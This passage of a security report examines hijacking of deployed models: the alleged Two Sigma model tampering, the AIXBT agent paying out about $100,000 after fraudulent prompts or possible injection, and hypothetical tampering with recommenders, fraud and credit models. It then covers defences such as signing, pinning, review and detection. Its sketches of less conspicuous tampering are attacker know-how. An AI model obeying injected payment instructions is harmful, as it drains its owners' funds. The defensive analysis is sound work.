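A simplified example, with invented numbers, illustrates the problem. Model 1 forecasts that a share will return *f*. Model 2 produces 0.8*f* + *u*, where *u* is new information that model 1 lacks. To avoid counting *f* twice, the firm stores a correction that subtracts 0.8*f* from model 2's forecast, and then adds the two models together:

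total with the correction = f + (0.8f + u − 0.8f) = f + u

An employee with write access to the stored correction sets it to zero:

total without the correction = f + (0.8f + u) = 1.8f + u

The firm now bets 80% more on *f*, even though nobody has touched model 1 or the code of model 2.

Suppose the firm buys $10 million of a share for each percentage point of forecast return. If *f* is 1% and *u* is 0.5%, it should buy $15 million, but without the correction it buys $23 million. If the share then rises or falls by 2%, the firm makes or loses $460,000 instead of $300,000. A change like this can therefore make money for one fund and lose it for another, depending on which shares each holds and how good model 1's forecasts for them are.

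The change can reverse a trade. If *f* is −0.6% and *u* is 0.8%, the correct total is 0.2%, and the firm buys $2 million of the share. Without the correction, the total is −0.28%, and the firm bets $2.8 million that the price will fall.

A modeller might want this because the altered model looks more valuable than it is. If model 1 is good, model 2 now shares its successes, and a firm that believes model 2's forecasts are original will credit model 2's designer. The firm may also rely on model 2 more. If it doubles model 2's share of the total, the sum becomes 2.6*f* + 2*u*, and the bet on *f* is 160% larger than if model 2 still had its correction.

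The duplication leaves a statistical trace. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from 0 for no such relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If *f* and *u* are unrelated and vary by similar amounts, the two models' forecasts have a correlation of 0 with the correction in place. Without it, the correlation is

0.8 / √(0.8² + 1²) ≈ 0.62

Anyone who compared the forecasts over a few months would probably notice a correlation that high. A more cautious employee could reduce the correction from 0.8 to 0.4, which would enlarge the bet on *f* by 40% and raise the correlation only to about 0.37. Anyone comparing the forecasts might think that was a coincidence, since many models learn from the same market data.

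Two Sigma also discovered the real changes through correlations. In 2023 its employees noticed that one modeller's forecasts resembled those of other models more than expected, and the firm began to investigate.

### The charges against Jian Wu

On 11 September 2025, US authorities brought criminal and civil cases against Jian Wu, who had joined Two Sigma in 2018 and become a senior vice president. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC accuses him of altering at least fourteen models that he had created or helped create. It alleges that he told the firm the models' forecasts were unique when his changes had made them effectively copies of other models' forecasts. As a result, the SEC says, Two Sigma traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

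The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which brought the criminal case, also alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform once approved. If so, the firm's approval process was also unreliable, because it relied on results the modeller could distort. The office says that when the firm discovered the scheme, Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

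Wu allegedly profited through his pay, not by trading on the altered forecasts himself. According to the SEC's complaint, quoted in Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*, Two Sigma came to believe his models were producing much more "alpha not captured by the firm's other models". Alpha is profit beyond what the market as a whole would have provided. Wu's pay rose from $2.8 million in 2021 to about $23.5 million in 2022. Two Sigma later cancelled $8 million of his performance grants for those two years but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses when the SEC filed its complaint.

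Wu could profit from the altered forecasts through his annual bonus, whereas an outsider who broke into celFS would have had to find a way to trade on them. His pay for 2022 was about a seventh of the $165 million that the changes allegedly cost clients, so altering a model can do far more harm than it earns the person who alters it.

Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In December 2023, before he was charged, he asked a court to make Two Sigma identify the employees who had discussed him with investors and journalists, so that he could sue them for defamation. In his filing, quoted by ThinkAdvisor, he blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. Wu also said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The court case ended in 2024, according to West Side Spirit.

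The SEC's order against Two Sigma supports Wu's complaint about weak controls, but the fact that many people could edit the database doesn't mean they were allowed to. His claim that modellers routinely changed live models is a stronger defence. If managers knew about this and let it happen, it would be hard to call his changes unauthorised. The alleged cover-up counts against him, since he would have had less reason to hide his work if he thought it was normal practice. But he might also have hidden it because he feared blame for the losses.

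He also linked the weak controls to a feud between Two Sigma's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. The firm had said in a March 2023 regulatory filing that the founders' disagreements were affecting employees' ability to carry out important projects. The filing makes his explanation for the slow repair plausible, but it is irrelevant to whether he had permission to change the models.

Wu is charged with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Prosecutors are also seeking his Manhattan apartment. The SEC wants him to give up his gains, pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business. He was a fugitive when the authorities announced the charges, and there appear to be no public reports of an arrest or trial since. The allegations are unproven, and because US federal courts don't normally begin a criminal trial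 without the defendant, the criminal case may stay unresolved while he is missing.

If the allegations are true, this was model hijacking by an insider. The SEC's findings against the firm are good evidence that somebody changed the models and that clients lost money, but the evidence about Wu's intentions still comes from only one side.

### AIXBT

An AI agent that can make payments gives an intruder a more direct way to profit. AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, built model portfolios with what its developer calls a "simulation wallet", though the wallet held real money. On 18 March 2025 AIXBT sent about $100,000 from it to an attacker, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025).

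The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* gives the amount as 55.5 ether, the Ethereum network's currency, then worth about $106,200. It says the attacker reportedly got into AIXBT's control dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts telling the agent to transfer the money. If so, the attacker didn't need to alter the model or steal the wallet's keys, because the agent carried out the payment as it would any instruction from its operators.

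The developer, who uses the name 0rxbt, called the incident a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. But The Block wrote that the attacker seemed to have used a series of social media posts to persuade AIXBT to pay, and to have gained control over part of its operations, possibly by injecting commands or data. It also did not rule out a scam. Nobody had published a detailed technical explanation at the time.

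The two versions call for different remedies. If the attacker used the dashboard, this was a hijacking, and a better login would help prevent another. If AIXBT paid because of posts that anyone could write, it was a prompt injection, and securing the dashboard would not fix the weakness. The developer had the best access to the evidence but also had a reason to defend the agent, because traders have to hold AIXBT's own cryptocurrency token to use its analysis service. Still, the team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, which fits a break-in.

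The versions may also be partly compatible. The Block says the agent paid after two "malicious replies", which an attacker inside the dashboard might have been able to queue. The amount lost is therefore much better established than how the attacker took it.

People with no funds in the wallet may also have lost money. AIXBT's token fell more than 21% that day, although cryptocurrency prices move a lot and some of the fall may have had other causes.

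### Shops, fraud detectors and lenders

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an intruder changed a shop's recommender to favour a seller. The closest evidence comes from Microsoft's work on planted text and Noever and McKee's work on doctored images, but neither team measured any effect on sales.

Still, an insider could earn money this way. Suppose 10,000 people a day search a shopping site for kettles, and that 5% buy the first one listed and 2% buy the second. An employee takes a bribe to raise one seller's ranking score slightly, which moves its $40 kettle from second place to first. With these invented figures, the seller gains 300 sales a day, worth $12,000, and the rival loses the same number. If the two kettles cost the same and the site charges both sellers the same commission, its own revenue doesn't change, so it has no financial loss to investigate. The rival sees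 only that its sales have fallen.

A disabled fraud detector would cost its owner money directly. If an intruder raised the blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, and 500 fraudulent payments a day scored between those values at an average of $80 each, the detector would let through an extra $40,000 a day. Cardholders often notice a fraudulent payment only when they check their statements. If their complaints took three weeks to reveal a pattern, the total would reach $840,000.

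An intruder who changes the threshold earns nothing unless they also make fraudulent payments or sell the information to people who do. An intruder who wanted to profit would probably avoid switching the detector off, since the number of blocked payments would drop to zero and somebody would investigate. Exempting a few accounts would be less conspicuous and would keep other criminals from drawing attention to the change.

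A loss could go unnoticed for longer if the altered model assesses credit. An intruder could make a lender's model underestimate the chance that applicants with a certain employer code won't repay. If accomplices used that code to take out 200 loans of $10,000 each before the first repayments were due, the lender would have paid out $2 million before it saw a missed payment. Its staff might then blame bad luck or a weak economy.

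An intruder could also make the model refuse creditworthy applicants. The lender would lose some interest income. Much of the harm would fall on the applicants, who might have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, and the lender's accounts would not show this extra cost.

There seem to be no public reports of an intruder altering a working fraud or credit model for money. Banks may keep such cases quiet, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that they don't happen. The methods need only the kinds of write access that intruders and employees have had elsewhere. The amounts in these examples show how losses could build up and are not estimates of what criminals have taken.

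### What limits the losses

How much money a hijacking costs depends on how fast the losses build up, how long they continue and how much the victims can recover:

lasting loss = loss per day × days until someone stops it − money recovered

The changes at Two Sigma continued for about 21 months, so the $165 million loss averaged roughly $8 million a month, though it was probably uneven. Finding the changes a year earlier might have saved clients a great deal. AIXBT sent the money in response to two prompts, so quicker detection would have saved little unless someone had stopped the payment before it went out.

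Position limits, which cap how much a fund may hold of one investment, reduce the first term. If the firm in the illustrative example had a limit of $20 million per investment, its mistaken purchase would have been $20 million instead of $23 million. That is still $5 million too much, and the limit would not have affected the reversed trade, which was only $2.8 million. Position limits work well against one enormous bet, but an altered model can make thousands of moderately wrong trades that are all within the limits. A limit on how much the whole fund may depend on one forecast would be more useful here, but the firm would have to calculate that dependence from what the models actually did, not from their approved descriptions.

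The $165 million was less than 0.3% of the $60 billion that Two Sigma manages. Spreading money across many models and investments probably helped keep the share low, because the altered models could move only part of the total. But the losses fell on certain clients, so they may have been a much larger share of those clients' money.

AIXBT's wallet also limited the loss, because the attacker could take only what it held. The developer said the core systems were unaffected. The owner of an agent that makes payments can limit losses by giving it a small balance and refilling it by hand, or by requiring a person to approve any payment above a certain size. Lenders can cap the size of a loan that a model may approve on its own, though many small loans can still add up to a large sum.

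Whether the money can be recovered depends mainly on how it moved. A bank can often reverse a disputed card payment, but if the thief already has the goods, this usually shifts the loss to the shop or another bank. Nobody can cancel a confirmed transfer of ether, so AIXBT's owner would have needed the thief's cooperation or help from an exchange where the thief tried to sell. Share trades are also normally final. Two Sigma's clients recovered their losses because the firm could afford to pay them, and a smaller firm might have gone bankrupt. A shopper can return a disappointing kettle, but a rival seller that lost the sale has no similar way to recover it.

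Reconciliation means comparing two independent records to find differences, such as a firm's list of trades and its bank's record of payments. It would quickly reveal AIXBT's missing money because the wallet's balance would be wrong. It would probably have found nothing at Two Sigma, since the firm made each trade and presumably recorded it correctly. The error was in the reason for the trade, and to find it the firm had to compare the models with one another or, as part of reviewing changes, compare the live parameters with the approved ones.

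The table applies the same three limits to each kind of system. Only the first two rows describe real losses.

| System | Evidence | Would a size limit help? | Can the victim recover the money? | Would ordinary reconciliation find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma's trading models | SEC findings in a settlement; criminal case unproven | Partly, because many trades can be wrong without being large | Yes, because the firm repaid its clients | Probably not |
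| AIXBT's payment agent | Loss reported; route disputed | Yes, the wallet's balance capped the loss | Unlikely | Yes, but after the payment |
| Shopping recommender | Conjecture | Partly, if the shop caps how far a boost can move a product | Shoppers can often return goods, but rival sellers can't recover lost sales | No, because the sales are genuine |
| Fraud detector | Conjecture | Yes, caps on each payment and account | Often for cardholders, at a cost to shops or banks | Yes, once customers dispute payments |
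| Credit model | Conjecture | Yes, caps on each loan, but small loans add up | Only from borrowers who can pay | Only after borrowers miss payments |

Financial firms built most of these limits to deal with bad luck, mistakes and ordinary theft, so the limits work best against a hijacking that looks like one of those. A large payment to a stranger sets off the same alarms whether a thief or a hijacked agent sends it. But a hijacked model that favours one seller, or trades a little too heavily on one forecast, may not set off any alarms, because every sale and trade is real.

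## Preventing, detecting and undoing a takeover

Most known takeovers of deployed models began with a missing login, an unpatched flaw, a stolen key or an edit that nobody checked. Each has a fairly ordinary defence, but none of these defences is complete.

| Step in the takeover | Defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a server | Login by default, closed network | Employees and anyone with a stolen password |
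| Exploiting a code flaw | Prompt updates | Flaws without a fix, and malicious updates |
| Moving on to other systems | Narrow permissions, separate keys | Whatever the first system is allowed to change |
| Getting a bad model loaded | Data-only formats, pinned versions, signatures | Models that were bad from the start |
| Editing a prompt, weight or parameter | Review by a second person | Changes that the reviewer misreads |
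| Keeping the change hidden | Logs, test inputs, comparison of outputs | Small changes aimed at few people |

### Closing the ways in

A login that is on by default protects owners who never read the security instructions. It would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers, who sent jobs to open clusters. Owners can add a second barrier by putting the inference server on a network that only the gateway can reach. Limiting outgoing connections also helps. The intruders in Microsoft's LiteLLM case sent the stolen keys to their own server, which would have been much harder if the gateway could connect only to its database and the model providers.

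Deciding how fast to install updates is harder. Attackers were using the MLflow flaw within hours after it was assigned a CVE, so a week's delay would have been dangerous. But the malicious LiteLLM release was available for only about two hours, and owners who waited a day avoided it. A reasonable compromise is to install a fix at once if attackers are already using the flaw, and to hold other updates for a few days.

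An inference server needs to read the model's files but rarely to change them. If its cloud role is read-only, an intruder on the server may still alter the weights in memory, but the stored copy stays intact and restarting the server reloads it. People's permissions need similar limits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) points out that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write access could change every model the organisation owned, so one stolen account could be enough to replace them all.

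### Pinning a model to one version

Data-only formats such as safetensors stop a model file from running code, but an attacker can still swap one set of weights for another. To prevent this, Unit 42 advises developers to pin each model, which means requesting one exact version by an identifier that depends on its contents, instead of the latest version under a name. If the clinic in the dental example had pinned its model, its software's request would have failed because the attacker's repository didn't contain that version.

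A failed request still leaves the clinic without a model. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning and checking the model once, then keeping a copy in storage the company controls. It also suggests searching the company's code for model names, including in comments and default values. A company that pins a model version also keeps any fault in that version until somebody changes the pin.

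### How model signing works

A pin accepts one version. Model signing lets an owner accept new versions too, as long as they come from the right publisher. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a common standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The process, which NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explain, works like this:

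1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights and configuration files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different one.
2. The software lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and releases the signature alongside the model.
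4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature with the publisher's public certificate. It then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.
5. If anything differs, the software refuses to load the model.

Suppose an intruder alters one weight of a model in a company's registry. The file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder updates the manifest to match, the manifest's signature is no longer valid. The intruder could sign the new manifest with a different key, but this works only if the company's software accepts signatures from anyone. The software therefore needs a list of the publishers it trusts.

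It also has to reject a model with no signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) makes this point in a proposal for KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters. The proposed design puts the check in the component that downloads the model, since no earlier component handles the files. In strict mode, the server doesn't start if the check fails for any reason. In a second mode, it starts anyway and records a warning. Kliukovkin recommends the second mode only while owners are moving existing models to the new system.

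Publishers who sign models with private keys have to protect those keys, which many would find a nuisance. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype, tested by Google on Kaggle, that avoided this by signing each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as proof of identity and a short-lived certificate. A public log recorded every signature. An attacker who stole the account could still have produced a valid signature, but the real owner might have noticed it in the log.

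### What a valid signature can't show

A signature shows who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since. The signature is just as valid if the model was malicious before it was signed. For example, a contractor could train a bank's fraud detector to approve payments that carry a secret reference code, and the bank could then sign the model in good faith.

Programmers can often check a signed program by recompiling its source code and comparing the hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that retraining a model doesn't provide the same check, because training has no single correct output. An attacker who controls the training environment can therefore produce valid records for a poisoned model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes admitting a model only if it comes with verifiable evidence about its training and release. This evidence reduces the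 opportunities for tampering, but its value depends on the honesty of whoever runs the training.

Signature checks also don't stop an attacker who controls the storage from replacing a model with an older, faulty version. If a publisher signs version 1, finds a serious fault and signs version 2, the signature on version 1 will still pass. Kliukovkin suggests checking the model's name and version as well as the signer, but leaves open how to confirm that a version is current.

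Many people also run a different file from the one the publisher signed. Large models often don't fit on ordinary computers, so volunteers and companies make compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits. Whoever compresses a model can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't prove the copy came from the original weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the 200 most popular repositories of GGUF models, most of them compressed, to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and compare hashes. None of the repositories recorded everything Liu and Tsai's method requires.

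Liu and Tsai still managed to reproduce seven of eight compressed files from four repositories exactly, using standard PC processors. To do so, they supplied two details that the publishers' descriptions had left out: a compiler setting that affects rounding, and a list of which parts of the model the publisher had compressed less. Publishers could easily record both. An approximate comparison is a poor substitute for exact reproduction, because a carefully chosen edit escaped the statistical test that Liu and Tsai tried.

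The biggest gap for hijacking is that a signature usually covers only the model's folder. System prompts, blocking thresholds, ranking weights and stored returns policies are often kept in a database instead. All three known insider cases involved such settings, so a signature on the model's files would not have exposed them. Kliukovkin's design also depends on nobody having tampered with the settings that control which model the server loads and whether it checks that model.

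An owner can close much of this gap by putting the prompt and other settings in files and signing those too. Each change then needs a new signature, so somebody has to decide which changes to sign.

### How many people sign and check models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Figures for other publishers are older and count signatures on individual edits, a practice that predates signing whole models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed edits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Programmers in general also leave most of their edits unsigned. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that users had correctly signed 9.65% of the roughly 400,000 edits they made themselves to the projects it covered.

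The models that companies are likely to choose are probably safer than the overall figure for Hugging Face suggests. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 6.6% of the models released there with weights used safetensors, a safe format, but that figure counts an obscure student project the same as a model with millions of users. In Qin and colleagues' survey of popular new repositories, only 9.3% contained pickle files.

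Signatures help only if someone checks them, and the evidence that people do is discouraging. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found that public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as dangerous. They then searched 1,156 Python files for recurring ways of loading these models and found none that checked a hash or the model's origin. Some developers had explicitly switched off a safety option.

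This sample probably makes developers look more careless than they are, because it includes only code that uses flagged models. Scanners raise many false alarms, so a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. A search for recurring patterns can also miss a check that only a few projects use, but if checking were common, the search would probably have found it.

### Reviewing prompts and parameters as strictly as code

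Software companies usually require a second programmer to approve a change to important code. A change to a prompt or a ranking weight can affect just as many people, so it needs a second person's approval too. The insider cases show several ways a review can fail. In February 2025 xAI's reviewers missed the harmful instruction, in May somebody bypassed xAI's review, and at Two Sigma nobody read the tickets.

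To prevent a bypass, the company can remove everyone's direct write access to the live settings. Only a deployment program can then change them, and only after a second person approves the change. The engineer at the shop could still propose a new prompt for the returns assistant, but her password alone would no longer be enough to deploy it. For emergencies, the company can let one person restore the last approved version but not introduce a new one.

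Reviewers are less likely to miss a harmful change if they can see its effects. A list of questions that Grok answered differently after the change might have exposed the instruction its reviewers overlooked. For a recommender, the deployment program could score a fixed set of posts with the old and new settings. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with a new report weight but would probably object on seeing that post A, which many people would report, had moved above post B.

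This would slow down a company that adjusts its ranking every few days, as X seems to. The company could give small adjustments a lighter review, provided that it measures them from the last fully reviewed value. Otherwise someone could raise a weight by 61% through five successive increases of 10%, without a full review.

Published guidance offers little help with such details. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024), a study for the UK government, collected 45 recommendations from 67 publications and found a lack of information on how to carry them out.

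### Detecting a change

The simplest way to detect a takeover is to run a program every night that hashes the prompt, thresholds, weights and parameters in use and compares the hashes with those of the approved version. At Two Sigma, such a check would have revealed an altered parameter within a day instead of after 21 months. The owner also needs a log of every change, with the time and the account that made it. The log should be kept on a separate system, because an intruder who can edit the settings may be able to edit a log stored beside them.

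These checks can miss a change in memory or in a part of the system that nobody listed. To catch such changes, the owner can also send the live system a fixed set of test inputs with known correct results. If the blocking threshold is 0.80, a test payment that scores 0.90 should be blocked, so if it goes through, somebody has raised the threshold. In the ranking example, post A should score −2.70, and a score of 0.30 would mean that the report weight had dropped to zero.

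Language models are harder to test this way because their wording can vary, so the owner has to compare the content of the answers. Tests can also miss changes aimed at particular users, as in Rehberger's attack on Grok. Testers should reach the model through the same route as ordinary customers, from accounts with different locations and histories. They should also add new questions regularly, since an intruder who knows the test set can make the system answer those questions correctly.

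A third method is to compare what users actually see with what they saw before. Suppose harmful posts normally make up 1.0% of views on a platform, and an altered ranking raises this to 1.3%. The platform checks one random sample of views from before the change and one from after it. It wants a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise of this size (the power). The number of views in each sample must then be about

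n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power. With the figures above,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0128) / 0.003² ≈ 19,800

The first sample would contain about 198 harmful views and the second about 257. A platform with two billion daily users could collect such a sample in a day by taking one view from every 100,000 people. If staff spent 30 seconds on each view, reviewing both samples would take 330 hours, which a large company could easily staff. A shop whose assistant has 500 conversations a day would need about 40 days to collect one sample.

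A targeted change is much harder to detect in the overall figures. If the rise affected only 1% of users, the overall share would go from 1.0% to 1.003%, and detecting the change would take about 173 million views per sample. Testing that 1% separately would take only 19,800 views per sample, but the platform would have to know which group to test. Testing 100 groups every day at 5% significance would produce about five false alarms a day. A stricter level of 0.1% would reduce this to about one every ten days but would require about 43,000 views per sample.

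Large platforms can therefore notice a broad shift quickly, but finding its cause is harder, as Facebook's engineers discovered. A log of changes gives investigators a list of possible causes, which they can narrow by keeping a small random group of users on the last approved version. If everyone except that group sees more harmful posts, a recent change to the system is probably responsible. If that group sees more of them too, the cause may be a news event, a spam campaign or altered data that both versions use.

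### Restoring the model and its data

After discovering a takeover, investigators should isolate the machine and save a copy of its memory and logs before restarting anything, because a restart can erase an edit made in memory and the evidence of how it got there. Then they have to close the way in, or the intruder will return.

The next step is to restore the system from a copy that the owner verified before the intrusion and kept where the intruder couldn't change it. That copy has to include the prompts, settings, stored documents and application code as well as the weights. The RAGFlow intruders hid their code in the application's start-up files, so replacing only the model wouldn't have removed it. RAND lists the disruption from replacing and rechecking models among the main harms of an attack.

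Owners should replace their keys and passwords only after cleaning the system, or hidden code like RAGFlow's may capture the new ones. They also have to delete any login keys the intruders added, like the one Gund and Maniath describe on the LiteLLM gateway. If an intruder may have used their signing key, owners need a new one and cannot trust models signed with the old one since the break-in. They should also block the altered model by its hash so that nobody reinstalls it by mistake.

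A recommender's training data must also be cleaned after a takeover, because the model learns from what people did while the ranking was wrong. If it trains on the last 30 days of likes and follows, and the intrusion lasted six days, removing those days discards a fifth of the data. After a takeover as long as the one at Two Sigma, no clean recent data would remain, except from any users the company had kept on the approved version. If nobody knows when the intrusion began, it is safest to remove data starting from the last date on which the live settings matched the approved ones.

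Garraghan describes a method called "reject on negative impact", in which engineers measure how each training example affects a model's accuracy and discard those that lower it. This may help against planted data, but it is less suited to an altered ranking, because the likes came from real people who responded honestly to what they saw.

The owner also has to tell the people affected, because restoring the system doesn't undo all the harm. Customers who were told a false returns policy may have thrown away a receipt. Applicants refused by an altered credit model need a new decision. Users of a hijacked feed may still follow accounts that the intruder promoted, so the platform could show them a list of the accounts they started following during the hijacking.

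### What law and standards require in December 2026

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This wording fits an outside hijacker well, but it is less clear that an employee counts as a third party. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* also mentions measures against poisoned data and poisoned models.

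The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. Cooley, a law firm, gives the current dates:

| High-risk system | Date the duties begin |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
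| Systems for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Cooley adds that if a type of system is lawfully on the market before the article's date, it can stay on sale without new duties until its design changes significantly. A lender's credit model would eventually come under the article. Cooley's examples of high-risk systems don't include social feeds or shopping recommenders, so the article may never apply to the kind of model whose hijacking would affect the most people.

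Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively using. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and a final report on an incident is due within a month. The rest of the Act's security requirements take effect in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

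ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says the duty extends to open-source software stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, as far as they take part in developing a product. This matters because much of the serving stack is open source. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that makers must report even on products they no longer support, which would include old versions that owners never replaced.

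TechTarget gives introducing malicious code into a product as an example of a severe incident. A tampered release like LiteLLM's would seem to fit, if the Act covers the project's developers. But the duty to report falls on whoever makes a product, not on every company that uses it, so if an employee secretly rewrote the prompt of a bank's own chatbot, the bank would probably have nothing to report under this Act.

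The UK relies on voluntary guidance. In its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, the government asks developers to release hashes of the model components they share and to log changes to system prompts. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, the same year, and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but customers can require it in contracts.

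NIST's guidance in the United States is also voluntary. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, its taxonomy of attacks and remedies draws on more than 400 references and is thorough but repetitive, with some attacks listed under several headings. Their comparison found no entry for malicious code hidden in a model file. The taxonomy also does not cover attacks on the surrounding platform, which are left to ordinary security guidance, so an owner who used only the taxonomy would miss several of the most common ways attackers get in.

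### The cost objection

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that signing and checking a model at every stage of its life is impractically slow on ordinary processors, because some models exceed a terabyte and every alteration requires a new signature. It proposes using GPUs instead.

Kliukovkin's measurements suggest that the time hashing adds depends mainly on when the hash is computed. Downloading a 140-gigabyte model took 37 minutes in his test. Reading the file again afterwards to compute its hash raised the total to 57 minutes, 53% more. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived.

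However, the data arrived at only about 63 megabytes a second. On much faster storage, hashing could become the slowest step, so the objection may still hold for companies that repeatedly move huge models between fast machines. Kliukovkin also measured only the hashing, not the signature check, and his results support a proposal he wrote himself.

A safer way to deliver models can also save time. Kliukovkin packaged models like ordinary cluster software, so that each package has an identifying hash and a machine can keep a copy. The first delivery took about twice as long as a plain download. After that, the machine could start another copy of the 140-gigabyte model in under 12 seconds, compared with about 41 minutes if it had to download the model again.

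Staff time probably costs more than computing. Reviewing every prompt and parameter slows down experiments, and a strict signature check can keep a service offline if somebody damages a file. For a large firm, these drawbacks are small next to a serious loss. Two Sigma paid $255 million in repayments and penalties. Ten full-time reviewers at an assumed $500,000 a year each would have cost less than $9 million over the 21 months.

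Few companies have that much at stake, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest review for settings that affect many people or a lot of money. A company with only one engineer has nobody to review her changes, but it can still require logins, pin its models, keep a clean copy, and send its change log to a manager's account where the engineer can't edit it.
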